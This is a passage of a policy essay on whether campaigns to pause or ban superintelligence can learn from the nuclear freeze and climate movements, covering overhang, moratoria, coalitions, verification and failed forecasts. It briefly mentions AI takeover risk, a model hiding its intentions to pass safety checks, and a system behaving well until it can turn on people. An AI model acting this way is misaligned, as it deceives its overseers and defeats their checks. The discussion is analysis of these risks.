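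The careful company's advantage is the weakest number in that calculation. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Alexander's option is equivalent to a nationalist race for dominance, because in both, people who consider themselves the good side speed up a dangerous technology to get it before the bad side does. If the careful company's risk is 38 percent instead of 20, stopping it would sacrifice almost nothing.

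A company could also pause conditionally. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a company that halts its capability research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if its rivals do not follow. It would fall somewhat behind without losing the race. Irving concedes that the company would have to judge whether its pause was influencing others, and companies rarely act on such ambiguous evidence.

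A law that paused every American company would keep any of them from losing ground to domestic rivals, but they could still lose ground to China. Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months (quoted by StanislavKrym). A domestic pause might shrink that lead by less than the length of the pause. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that it would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have weaker American models to imitate and less advanced methods to steal. Parrack (2026) adds in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that this matters more than a few months' lead in research. That advantage depends partly on export controls, so a pause would be riskier if chip smuggling grew.

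A temporary ban may also end in a sudden catch-up. If companies keep buying chips while they may not train stronger models, they will have far more computing power when the ban ends. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) lists this "hardware overhang" among the factors that could raise the danger from AI. In Gan's example, computing power quadruples in a year, which doubles the speed of research. A laboratory that paused for a year and then went back to spending half of its computing power on capabilities would do in about 11 months the work that would otherwise have taken 18. The pause would therefore delay the final stage by only about five months, and the last steps would come faster than if nobody had paused.

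Nuclear testing also surged after a pause. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed on September 1, 1961, after preparing in secret, and carried out dozens of tests that autumn, including the largest explosion ever set off. Climate policy has no equivalent, since a country that suspends coal power for a year does not burn extra coal afterward to make up for it.

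Governments could reduce the overhang by limiting chips and data centers during a pause, as Sanders's moratorium would, or by raising the permitted level of training in steps. Both would increase companies' costs, and neither would address another possible drawback of delay. McAleese notes that superintelligence might protect people from other dangers, such as engineered diseases, and that postponing it would leave them exposed for longer. Delay therefore lowers the total danger only if the risk from AI is large compared with these other risks.

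### Do moratoria end when their supporters intend?

In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that governments either lift moratoria quickly or turn them into indefinite bans. If so, a campaign for a pause of several years will probably get something much shorter or much longer. Barnett gave a 10 to 50 percent chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years. He reasoned that nobody knows how to prove that a model is safe, particularly one that might be hiding its intentions, so a pause that requires such proof may never end. Governments would also be nervous about lifting it because of the overhang. He thought that enforcing a ban for decades would probably require a worldwide police state, because training keeps getting cheaper.

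Campaigners can learn something more useful from his two examples of moratoria that governments soon lifted. In both cases, work resumed because somebody had met a condition, which is what most supporters of an AI pause say they want. In July 1974 leading biologists called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed on precautions suited to the danger of each experiment. The National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976. In November 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration told 23andMe to stop selling genetic health reports, then allowed them back in stages from 2015 as the company supplied evidence.

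Barnett's third example is a pause that lasted more than three years. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments that might make influenza and two other viruses more dangerous. When it lifted the pause, it introduced a new review process. President Trump ordered another halt in May 2025.

The indefinite bans also vary in how well they fit Barnett's argument. He included the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 because the treaty of 1963 made it law. But the moratorium had collapsed before the treaty, which let the superpowers test underground for almost three more decades. Bans on cloning people and on editing the genes of embryos that will become children fit better. They have no end in sight, partly because many people have moral objections that no safety study could answer. Even so, Britain made an exception in 2015 for replacing faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that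 supply its energy, although daughters born this way can pass the change on to their own children.

Germany is Barnett's best evidence that industry can fail to get a pause lifted. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the government ordered the country's oldest reactors to shut for three months. They never restarted, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. The utilities that owned them had customers, lawyers and political allies, but they received about €2.4 billion in compensation and never got to reopen their plants. However, Germany had already passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, so the policy did not begin with the moratorium.

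These cases suggest that a pause is more likely to end on time if it has a condition that someone can meet and an official who can confirm that it has been met. The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has both, because it ends when a new department has staff and rules. The *Statement on Superintelligence* requires a broad scientific consensus and strong public support, and opponents could spend decades disputing whether either exists. Yudkowsky and Soares would not object to such a long delay if alignment remained unsolved. People who give more weight to the cures they might miss have good reason to insist on a clearer condition.

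### How much time is there?

The nuclear freeze campaign had time to move slowly. Forsberg's "Call" preceded the 1987 missile treaty by more than seven years, and although the arsenals were dangerous throughout that time, governments could still reduce them later. Climate policy has taken much longer. Governments signed the first global climate convention in 1992, and emissions were still near their peak in 2025.

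AI may not allow so much time. Amodei notes that AI models could barely program four years earlier and now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* expects companies to build smarter-than-human AI within 1 to 10 years. Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026) that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told a Toronto audience in November that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years." In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, but put the chance of a rapid takeoff to AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent. The two forecasts differ partly because Christiano was describing a danger and Erdil a level of capability.

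If a campaign against AI waited as long for a treaty as the freeze campaign did, the treaty would come in late 2030, counting from the *Pause Giant AI Experiments* letter of March 2023, or in the spring of 2034, counting from the month Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill. Both dates fall after Christiano's three years end and well before Erdil's median. Someone who agrees with Erdil can therefore plan for a long campaign with elections and treaty talks, while someone who agrees with Christiano has to consider whatever the present government might accept.

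A climate law that comes ten years late still prevents later warming, but a ban on superintelligence may prevent nothing if somebody has already built one. A short pause could therefore be worth having even in the threshold model. If lowering the risk takes ten years of research, a two-year pause would not lower it directly, but it would give negotiators two more years to secure the other eight.

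## Which lessons of the nuclear freeze still hold for AI?

The nuclear freeze campaign won a vote in Congress but never got a freeze. The House rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982, then passed one by 278 to 149 the following May. The resolution did not bind the president, and in October 1983 the Senate set aside its own version by 58 to 40. Weeks later the first American cruise missiles arrived in Britain and the first Pershing II missiles in West Germany, despite huge marches in both countries. The Soviet Union then walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles.

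According to The Nation's *Remembering June 12*, the freeze movement's protests peaked with the New York march of 1982 and declined steadily afterward. Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate for president in 1984, supported the freeze and lost 49 states. In 1987 the national freeze organization merged with an older peace group, SANE.

By then American policy had changed a great deal. Early in Reagan's first term, a defense official had said that the country could recover from an all-out nuclear war in two to four years, and that everybody would survive "if there are enough shovels to go around," as Lovely recalls. In January 1984 Reagan told Congress that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. In December 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty that eliminated their intermediate-range missiles. The treaty went further than a freeze for that class of weapon. Anyone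 who credits the campaign has to explain how a movement that peaked in 1982 helped produce the treaty.

### Why did Reagan change course?

Wittner, a historian of the disarmament movement, thinks public pressure did much to turn Reagan toward arms control. Some of his best evidence comes from inside the administration. David Gergen, Reagan's communications director, recalled a widespread view there that the freeze was "a dagger pointed at the heart of the administration's defense program." In October 1983 Reagan told his secretary of state, George Shultz, that if arms control remained an issue, maybe he should go to see the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. One campaign participant, writing for CounterPunch, remembers Reagan ignoring the freeze completely, but Gergen's and Shultz's accounts make that hard to believe.

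In *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf finds that protest helped get the Reagan administration to negotiate sooner than it otherwise would have. Talks on long-range weapons opened in June 1982, the month of the New York march, but produced no treaty until 1991.

In *A Winter of Discontent* (1990), the sociologist David Meyer explains both the freeze campaign's influence and its decline. Reagan had shut moderate supporters of arms control out of government, so they lent the campaign their expertise and respectability. The concessions that the movement won then weakened it. Once the administration softened its language and resumed negotiating, many of these moderates went back to ordinary politics. Congress meanwhile turned the demand for a freeze into a resolution that members could support with little political risk.

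Henry Maar gives the grassroots more credit in *Freeze!*, a history of the movement. According to Lovely, he concludes that religious groups were the movement's most important backers and calls the Catholic bishops its "moral backbone." In May 1983 the bishops voted 238 to 9 for a pastoral letter that supported halting the testing, production and deployment of new nuclear weapons. Reagan could accuse peace activists of naivety more easily than he could accuse the bishops of it.

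Many conservatives instead credit Western strength, arguing that Moscow gave up its missiles because NATO had deployed its own, which the protesters had tried to prevent. Other writers emphasize Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985, wanted to spend less on weapons, and accepted terms that earlier Soviet leaders had refused. Beth Fischer argues in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that Reagan changed before Gorbachev arrived, mainly because the events of autumn 1983 made him fear an accidental war. Soviet leaders seem to have worried that a NATO exercise that November was cover for a real attack. Reagan had also watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and written in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed."

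These explanations are more compatible than their supporters suggest, because the terms of the 1987 treaty came from an offer Reagan made under pressure from protesters. In November 1981, weeks after enormous marches in Western Europe, he proposed to cancel NATO's planned missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Several of his officials expected Moscow to refuse, and it did. Protest helps explain why Reagan made the offer, the NATO missiles gave Moscow a reason to accept it later, and Gorbachev was the leader who did. But European protesters mattered most for that offer. The American freeze campaign was still small and had adopted a national strategy only eight months earlier.

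In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Charlie Harrison estimates that the campaign's protests raised the chance of Reagan's shift by 20 to 40 percentage points and the chance of the treaties that followed by 5 to 15 points. If protest affected the treaties only through Reagan's shift, the midpoints of these ranges (30 and 10 points) imply that the shift raised the chance of the treaties by about 33 points. Gorbachev could therefore have had a large influence on the treaties too.

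Harrison also estimated an influence of 5 to 15 points on Kazakhstan's decision to give up the nuclear weapons it inherited from the Soviet Union, and 1 to 15 points on Sweden's decision in the 1960s not to build any. In Kazakhstan, a movement led by the poet Olzhas Suleimenov forced the Soviet authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 nuclear tests planned for 1989, and the test site closed two years later. American money and technical help also mattered a great deal to the country's disarmament. In Sweden, a bomb looked expensive and offered little protection, and building one would have split the governing party.

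All of these figures are rough guesses. Harrison spent two to four hours on each case, chose cases where protest might have mattered, and had taken part in AI protests. Harrison originally measured the effect of protests as 100 percent minus the chance of the same outcome without them, but changed the definition after a reader pointed out that this treats whatever happened as having been certain. The account of Reagan also gets the order of events wrong, describing him as moving from accusing the protesters of being manipulated to telling them "I'm with you." Reagan said "I'm with you" in a radio address in April 1982 and made the best-known accusation that October, so his words are poor evidence of a steady conversion. Harrison is probably right, though, that the campaign influenced Reagan more than it influenced the treaties.

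### Lovely, Rothman and Krauthammer

Lovely argues that people who want to stop AI do not have to "reinvent the wheel," because the freeze campaign has already shown how a simple and ambitious demand can build a mass movement. In the newsletter Obsolete, Lovely recalls doubting that anyone could stop an industry with so much money behind it. Researching how the freeze movement got Reagan to reverse himself on arms control helped persuade Lovely that stopping AI was "ambitious, but eminently achievable."

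Rothman was responding to a Semafor report of November 30, 2026, about an anti-AI group's new campaign to freeze AI development. He says AI's most dogmatic opponents have adopted the nuclear freeze as their model, and he revives Charles Krauthammer's charge that the original freeze was strategically vacuous.

A serious argument supported Krauthammer's position. In 1982 the Soviet Union had about 300 SS-20 missiles in place, most of them within range of Western Europe, while NATO had not yet deployed the missiles meant to counter them. A freeze would have preserved this imbalance and left Moscow little reason to give up the SS-20s. The 1987 treaty supports this reasoning, since the Soviet Union destroyed its missiles in exchange for the destruction of American missiles that a freeze would have forbidden.

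This objection is weak against a worldwide ban on superintelligence, which no rival has and nobody proposes to build as a bargaining chip. It is stronger against a pause that binds only American companies. The United States leads in chips and models, and its negotiators could offer to slow down if China did the same. They would have less to offer if Congress had already stopped American companies.

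Lovely's inference is also weak because, even if the campaign changed Reagan's position, the treaty needed a willing leader in Moscow, and American protesters did not put Gorbachev in power. Wittner argues that Western scientists and peace groups influenced Gorbachev's thinking too. If he is right, conversations between American and Chinese scientists may matter as much to an AI treaty as protests in Washington. But a campaign cannot count on China having a leader as willing as Gorbachev. The freeze is better evidence that a movement can push an American president toward talks than that the talks will succeed.

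### Does "stop" still bring people in?

A simple demand attracts people because they need no expertise to judge it. An op-ed in the Daily Hampshire Gazette, a newspaper from the part of Massachusetts where the first freeze votes took place, lists "one clear demand" as the first lesson for campaigners today. Nothing about AI prevents this from working again. "Do not build superintelligence" is as easy to understand as "stop building warheads," even if lawyers cannot agree on what superintelligence is.

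Polls taken in 2025 suggest that people like the idea:

| Poll | What respondents chose | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov for ControlAI, Britain, January 2025 | Ban the development of AI smarter than humans | 60% |
| Gallup, United States, spring 2025 | Keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 80% |
| Future of Life Institute, United States, autumn 2025 | Do not develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or never develop it | 64% |

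Pro-ban campaign groups paid for two of these polls. The Future of Life Institute's 64 percent combines people who want a conditional halt with people who want a permanent one, so it does not measure support for the permanent ban that Sanders proposes. Gallup asked whether people wanted safety rules even if they slowed AI development and did not mention a halt, which may be why it got the largest majority. All three polls came before AI agents attacked Hugging Face and before Sanders announced his bill, so opinion may have changed since.

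The support is not far below the 74 percent who favored a nuclear freeze in April 1982, but the campaign against AI has not drawn similar crowds. On October 20, 2026, Irreplaceable held its walkout in 50 cities and college campuses. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reports that about two dozen people came to the rally outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, the city where the industry is most concentrated. The same turnout at every site would have totaled about 1,200 people, roughly as many as signed the AI employees' letter in July. An estimated one million people marched for the nuclear freeze in 1982, although a photo caption in Solomon's *Time for a Transnational Uprising Against a Reckless Escalation* (2023) gives 750,000.

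Other AI protests have been small too. About two dozen people attended a September rally outside a technology conference (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*), and the November protest outside Anthropic drew more than 100. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) called a London march early in the year the biggest anti-AI protest ever, but no AI protest has yet been on the scale of the 1982 nuclear freeze rally.

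It may be too early to compare the AI campaigns with the nuclear freeze. Irreplaceable began only in August 2026, and at that age the freeze campaign consisted mostly of Randall Forsberg's pamphlet, the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race," and some activists in Massachusetts. The freeze campaign's big march came more than two years after the pamphlet. But campaigners have been asking for a pause in AI since March 2023, and measured from that date, they are already behind the freeze campaign.

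The freeze also gave people many more ways to take part. The Arms Control Association's article *Freeze!* counts 800 town meetings and 17 state legislatures that backed the proposal. Each meeting gave local people something to argue for and win. According to the Peace Economy Project, the pollster Patrick Caddell called the campaign "the most significant citizens' movement of the last century."

AI campaigners can reach people more easily than the freeze campaign could, but they ask less of them. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* is a petition promoted by video makers with more than 300 million combined subscribers, including Mark Rober and the science channel Kurzgesagt. Signing it takes a few seconds. The organizers use each signer's postal code to notify the right legislator, which is more useful than collecting names alone. Still, a member of Congress will probably take a full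 town meeting more seriously than a petition.

Local fights over data centers most resemble those meetings. *The People vs. AI* (Chow and Booth, 2026) describes nearly 200 activists, both Republicans and Democrats, who gathered in Virginia to oppose the centers. Like the ranchers who fought the MX missile, these activists object to what is being built near their homes, and they would not necessarily vote to ban superintelligence.

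A simple demand still wins public approval in polls and petitions, as it did for the nuclear freeze, but campaigners against advanced AI have not yet shown that it can draw large crowds to protests. Even the freeze gained less from its popularity than one would expect from the polls, because millions of people who favored it voted to reelect Reagan.

### A coalition from Sanders to Bannon

The freeze brought together people who agreed on little else. Lovely lists radical pacifists, retired admirals, Hollywood celebrities and people who wanted a balanced budget among its supporters. According to the Arms Control Association, 25 of the nation's largest trade unions endorsed it. With the bishops' support as well, the campaign was hard to dismiss as a project of the left.

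Opposition to superintelligence is at least as varied. Sanders wants to ban it by law, and Steve Bannon and the rapper will.i.am signed the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025). *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has endorsements from the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America. Its text, reprinted in *Say No To Reckless AI* on the campaign site Stop the Race to Replace Humans, contains the same conditional prohibition as the 2025 statement.

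These endorsements are weaker evidence of support for the prohibition than endorsements of the freeze were in 1982. The freeze was a single proposal, while the prohibition is one item in a long declaration that also covers children, families, jobs and the power of large companies. A union or a church group may have signed because of one of the other items.

The right-wing and left-wing parts of the coalition also want different policies. Humans First is a conservative group chaired by Amy Kremer, who was a Tea Party leader. According to the Miami Herald, it began inside the Center for AI Safety. Its "America First AI Policy" includes export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). On the left, Irreplaceable's partners include National Nurses United, the Women's March and Schools Drop ICE. These partners are unlikely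 to campaign for visa restrictions.

Spitfire News describes a similar problem in the campaign for the Kids Online Safety Act. The bill has supporters in both parties, but its Republican co-sponsor, Senator Marsha Blackburn, strongly implied that its purpose was to keep children from reading about transgender people. A Humans First organizer has praised Blackburn's plan for AI. Liberals who support a bill like that have to consider how their allies would use it.

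Disagreements like these would matter less if everyone campaigned for the same one-sentence demand. AI campaigners could drop their side issues, as Forsberg did, but their largest new organization, Irreplaceable, plans instead to spend 2027 bringing workers, parents, teachers, nurses and faith leaders together on a shared federal agenda. Such an agenda gives each group a reason to join but also something to object to.

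### Does a mutual demand still answer the charge of disarming alone?

Demanding a mutual slowdown still makes sense for AI if China is the country people worry about. Team Human's petition calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements," and a voter who fears China can sign it without wanting American companies to stop first. The lesson therefore holds for campaigns that want a treaty, but not for the domestic pause in the Sanders bill.

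In the 1980s, the call for both superpowers to freeze their arsenals persuaded voters much more than it persuaded the government. Reagan's officials said that even a mutual freeze would lock in a Soviet lead. An American president today would have trouble making that objection to an AI agreement, because American companies are ahead. But the president could still object that an agreement would give up a lead he expects to grow, even if it bound other countries equally.

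Opponents of the freeze also pointed out that protesters could put pressure on only one of the two governments. When a few independent activists in Moscow founded a group to build trust between the superpowers in June 1982, the authorities harassed them and confined a founder, the artist Sergei Batovrin, to a psychiatric hospital. AI campaigners face the same imbalance, since they can ask both the United States and China to stop but can vote against politicians only in the United States. The superpowers still reached an agreement in the 1980s, but the imbalance meant they had to wait until the Soviet leadership wanted one for its own reasons.

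### Do leaders adopt a weaker version?

Reagan never accepted the freeze, but he adopted parts of what its supporters wanted. He opened talks, softened his language and in October 1983 endorsed a "build-down," under which each side would retire more old warheads than it added new ones. These steps made him look less dangerous before an election. A leader adopts a weaker version of a demand when the demand is popular enough to threaten him and the weaker version can satisfy many of its supporters.

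With AI, weaker versions of what campaigners want have appeared before any mass movement. In July 2026 Sam Altman told reporters at the Capitol that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he also said OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the employees' petition. Two months later Trump and the companies signed their voluntary Accord. The executives' own fears, the summer's incidents and the companies' wish to influence the rules are better explanations for this than protest, since two dozen people outside OpenAI can hardly have forced it.

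This lesson still holds in a changed form. In the 1980s, the weaker version of the campaign's demand came from a government that had opposed the freeze, and supporters could count it as a concession. In 2026, much of it comes from the companies that campaigners want to stop. The title of Fight for the Future's *don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) describes the awkward position this puts campaigners in. They may look unreasonable if they reject the companies' proposals, but if they welcome them, they may lose the moderate supporters who make a movement respectable, as the freeze did when Reagan resumed talks.

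Campaigners can take some comfort from Reagan's offer of 1981. He adopted a proposal that some of his own officials did not expect to succeed, and six years later he signed a treaty on much the same terms because the Soviet Union had changed its mind. AI campaigners may not have that long, and AI companies cannot sign treaties, but their public promises would make it harder for Anthropic and OpenAI to object if Beijing proposed a halt.

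### Can opponents dismiss a demand that nobody can verify?

Reagan said that nobody could verify a freeze, but the House passed its freeze resolution anyway. The objection therefore did less to prevent the campaign from winning votes than people who cite the freeze as a warning tend to assume. But verification did matter to the public. In a CBS News/*New York Times* poll of May 1982, about seven in ten Americans favored a freeze, but most opposed one if either side could cheat undetected. Supporters included verification in their demand and pointed to satellites and seismometers, so voters could believe that cheating would be detected.

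Compliance is harder to verify for AI than for nuclear weapons, because the chips that train a forbidden model also serve ordinary customers. If an opponent of a treaty asks how the United States would know that China had stopped, AI campaigners have a weaker answer than Forsberg had. The lesson that a treaty must be verifiable therefore still holds, and it matters more now than it did in the 1980s. It matters less for a domestic law, because American regulators can inspect American companies.

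A campaign can begin before anyone knows how to verify everything it asks for. The op-ed in the Daily Hampshire Gazette credits the freeze's success to a solution that was simple and verifiable. But nobody showed that inspectors could check the whole freeze, and the 1987 treaty did not depend on their being able to. AI campaigners might do best to ask for a general halt in public while having a smaller measure ready that governments know how to verify. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* tried something similar when it asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that were "clear and verifiable". With less than a month to go, they had not agreed on any.

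## Which lessons of the campaigns against fossil fuels still hold for AI?

Climate campaigners have spent decades fighting companies that sell something people want, so in that respect their record is a closer guide to AI than the nuclear freeze campaign's. No government has met their largest demands, but weaker policies followed three of those demands: a British law in 2019, an American law in 2022 and a sentence in a UN agreement in 2023.

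### Did Extinction Rebellion cause Britain's net zero law?

Extinction Rebellion demanded that Britain reach net zero by 2025. Eight months after the group launched, the government passed a law setting the target at 2050. Charlie Harrison, who also made the rough estimates for the nuclear freeze, thinks protests raised the chance of Britain's 2019 climate policies by 40 to 70 percentage points. That is the highest figure for any of Harrison's cases.

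The order of events does not support such a high figure for the law itself. Britain already had a legal target of cutting emissions by 80 percent by 2050. In April 2018, *Government asks when UK should hit net-zero emissions* (Evans, 2018) reported that the government planned to seek advice about tightening it. The IPCC published its report on 1.5 °C of warming on October 8. A week later, ministers asked their official advisers, the Committee on Climate Change, to recommend a date for net zero (UK government, *UK climate targets*, 2018). Extinction Rebellion launched two weeks after that. On May 2, 2019, the committee recommended 2050 (Royal Meteorological Society, *UK net-zero emissions by 2050*, 2019), and the target became law in June.

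Harrison's figure also covers several outcomes, including stricter targets set by local councils and the 2050 law passing one to three years early. A researcher who had worked for Extinction Rebellion, and so had reason to be generous, gave the group only 5 to 20 percent of the credit for the national target.

Protest probably had more effect on the speed of the law and on smaller decisions. In April 2019 Extinction Rebellion blocked roads in central London for more than a week, and police made over a thousand arrests. On May 1 the House of Commons declared a climate emergency, which hardly anyone in Britain had called for before the group did. About 300 councils made similar declarations, many with a target of 2030. The Commons then approved the 2050 target without a vote. Theresa May also had a personal reason to pass the law quickly, because she had already announced her resignation as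 prime minister.

American evidence suggests that protest works best when the public already agrees. The Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) describes a study in which Jon Agnone found that each additional protest covered in the *New York Times* made environmental legislation 1.2 percent more likely to pass. Protest and favorable public opinion together had more influence than either alone. The fund pays for climate protests, so it has an interest in such findings, but this one fits the British case, where concern about the climate was rising before protesters blocked roads.

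The agreement between British parties did not last. In October 2025 the Conservatives, who had set the 2050 target, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act, which contains it.

### The Green New Deal and the Dubai summit

In November 2018, young activists from the Sunrise Movement occupied the office of Nancy Pelosi, who was about to become Speaker of the House, to demand a Green New Deal. The following February, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Ed Markey introduced a resolution outlining one. It called for a ten-year national mobilization to get all of the country's electricity from zero-emission sources, along with guaranteed jobs, health care and housing. The Senate rejected it by 57 votes to none, with most Democrats voting "present" to protest how Republicans had brought it to a vote.

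Joe Biden handled the demand for a Green New Deal much as Reagan had handled the nuclear freeze. His 2020 campaign website called the deal "a crucial framework," but he said in a debate that he did not support it. After Bernie Sanders left the race, Biden invited Ocasio-Cortez and Sunrise's director, Varshini Prakash, to join a task force and then adopted a target of carbon-free electricity by 2035.

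The Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022 contained roughly $370 billion for energy and climate, mostly as tax credits. It had no job guarantee and no requirement for utilities to use clean power, and it tied new offshore wind leases to new oil and gas leases. Senator Joe Manchin of coal-producing West Virginia, whose vote the bill needed, insisted on much of this. The Sunrise Movement helped make climate a priority for Democrats but had little influence over Manchin. Tax credits for wind power were already thirty years old, so the movement can claim more credit for the size of the law than for its design.

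Congress undid much of the law in July 2025. It set the credits for electric cars to end that September and those for home solar panels to end at the close of the year. Wind and solar developers got a short time to start building. Credits for nuclear power, batteries and carbon capture mostly survived. Supporters had expected the factories and jobs the law created in Republican districts to protect it. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans asked their colleagues to keep the energy credits, but nearly all of them voted for the cuts.

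The campaign to end fossil fuel use entirely won only a statement in a UN agreement. At the UN climate summit in Dubai in December 2023, more than a hundred countries wanted the agreement to call for a phase-out. The head of OPEC, the oil exporters' organization, urged its members to reject any text that targeted fossil fuels. The final agreement called on countries to contribute to "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems." No earlier summit had called for a move away from oil and gas, although governments had been meeting since 1995. Small island states, the European Union and cheaper renewable energy all contributed to this outcome, and nobody has separated their influence from that of the protesters.

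The next two summits did not build on the sentence. In Baku in 2024, Saudi Arabia resisted repeating it, and the main decisions left it out. In Belém in 2025, more than 80 countries backed a plan for carrying out the transition, but the final agreement did not mention fossil fuels. Brazil offered to draw up a voluntary plan outside the negotiations. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose in both years.

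In all three cases, campaigners made a maximal demand and politicians then adopted a milder policy, which was already partly under way or depended on someone the campaigners could not influence. Two of these gains shrank within a few years.

### Can a distant target become nearer policy?

British ministers could reject Extinction Rebellion's 2025 target for net zero emissions and still do part of what the group wanted, because emissions can be cut by any amount. The Climate Change Act divides the path to 2050 into five-year carbon budgets, so the current government also has a limit to meet. In spring 2019, The Conversation's *Net zero emissions by 2050 or 2025* described the campaigners' hope that a country aiming for 2025 might at least get there ten or twenty years late. It added that such an ambitious target might instead deter the government.

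AI has no unit equivalent to the tonne of carbon dioxide. Computing power comes closest, but as algorithms improve, a limit that was safe one year might not be safe the next. A politician who wants to compromise with a campaign against superintelligence also has many more options than a climate minister does, and some of them are unrelated to the danger.

In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht argues that the "radical flank" theory does not justify demanding an AI pause. The theory holds that extreme campaigners make moderate ones look reasonable. Leicht accepts that this works for climate policy, because activists welcome almost any measure that cuts emissions. But he argues that a weakened AI pause would probably bind only the United States, and that the chips, money and researchers would regroup in other countries. He also thought the radicals had no moderates to help. When Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez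 introduced their data center bill, moderate Democrats called it "idiocy" and "China First" instead of offering a gentler version.

The second objection is weaker now. Six months later Amodei proposed pacing and other executives endorsed it, so a moderate position now exists, although it came from the industry. The first objection is still strong against a long domestic pause, but it does not apply to every smaller measure. For example, outside testing and incident reports would not lead anyone to move chips abroad.

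The best evidence for a radical flank effect, in which radical groups increase support for moderate ones, comes from the campaign against oil. In November 2022 Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, London's orbital motorway, for several days. Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after. It reports in *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups* that people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. The survey had no comparison group that missed the news, so something else could explain the link. The researchers suspect that the effect works best in large movements, where the public can tell radicals and moderates apart. It may therefore be weaker for AI, since few people could name two AI safety groups.

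*Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* finds that the group did not turn the public or policymakers against net zero. The group did little to broaden awareness of climate change, but it forced politicians to take a position on new oil and gas licenses. Labour promised to issue no licenses for new fields and won the 2024 election. Just Stop Oil's demand was narrow enough for a party to adopt almost entirely, unlike a demand for "net zero by 2025."

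AI campaigners can still use a long-term demand to win policies in the near term, but they have to specify those policies themselves. Climate activists could let ministers choose the policies because almost any choice would have cut emissions.

### What happens when a deadline passes?

A date in a warning can be the deadline for acting or the date of the disaster itself, and audiences often confuse the two. The IPCC's 2018 report found that holding warming to 1.5 °C would require carbon dioxide emissions to fall about 45 percent below their 2010 level by 2030. Headline writers turned this into twelve years to save the planet, and Ocasio-Cortez said her generation felt the world would end in twelve years if nobody addressed climate change. In June 2018 Greta Thunberg shared an article in which a scientist supposedly warned that climate change would wipe out humanity unless people stopped using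 fossil fuels within five years. In 2023 critics shared her post as a failed prophecy, although it had not said anyone would die by then.

In *Apocalypse now? Communicating extreme forecasts* (2021), Rode and Fischbeck collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since 1970. The predicted dates of 48 had passed by the end of 2020. They argue that each failed prediction makes the next warning harder to believe. Their count does not measure trust, however, and weather forecasts provide better evidence about it.

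LeClerc and Joslyn tested how false alarms affect people's willingness to follow advice in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015). Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer program. Those who received many false alarms followed the advice less often and made worse decisions. When the forecast included the probability of freezing, participants followed the advice more often and made better decisions. Simmons and Sutter found a similar pattern outside the laboratory in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). Tornadoes killed more people in places where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the false alarm rate was associated with 12 to 29 percent more deaths.

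False alarms may reduce trust in extinction warnings less than they reduce trust in tornado warnings. People hear tornado warnings every year and can learn how far to trust them, while extinction warnings are rarer and come from many different people. Support for climate policy has not visibly collapsed when predicted dates proved wrong, and one likely reason is that floods and record summers keep confirming the general warning.

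AI forecasters run a greater risk because their dates are often only a few years away, so audiences will still remember who said what. In June 2023 Matt Clifford, an adviser to the British prime minister, said that within two years AI could be powerful enough to "kill many humans." He was describing what AI might be able to do, just as Thunberg's post described a last chance to act. But people remember the shorter claim that AI would kill many humans within two years, and the two years passed without mass deaths. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, has its date in the title, though Kokotajlo's own median forecast at the time was 2028. If 2027 passes without the events it describes, opponents of a ban will be able to cite the title alone as a failed prediction.

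An AI takeover would also give no warning comparable to a hot summer, because a system waiting for its chance might behave well until the end. But forecasters can point to their past predictions of when AI would gain certain abilities. People who said in 2023 that AI would soon do most of the programming at AI companies have been proved right, which is a reason to take their other forecasts seriously. It is weaker evidence about whether AI will turn on people, since someone who correctly predicts a machine's abilities can still be wrong about its behavior.

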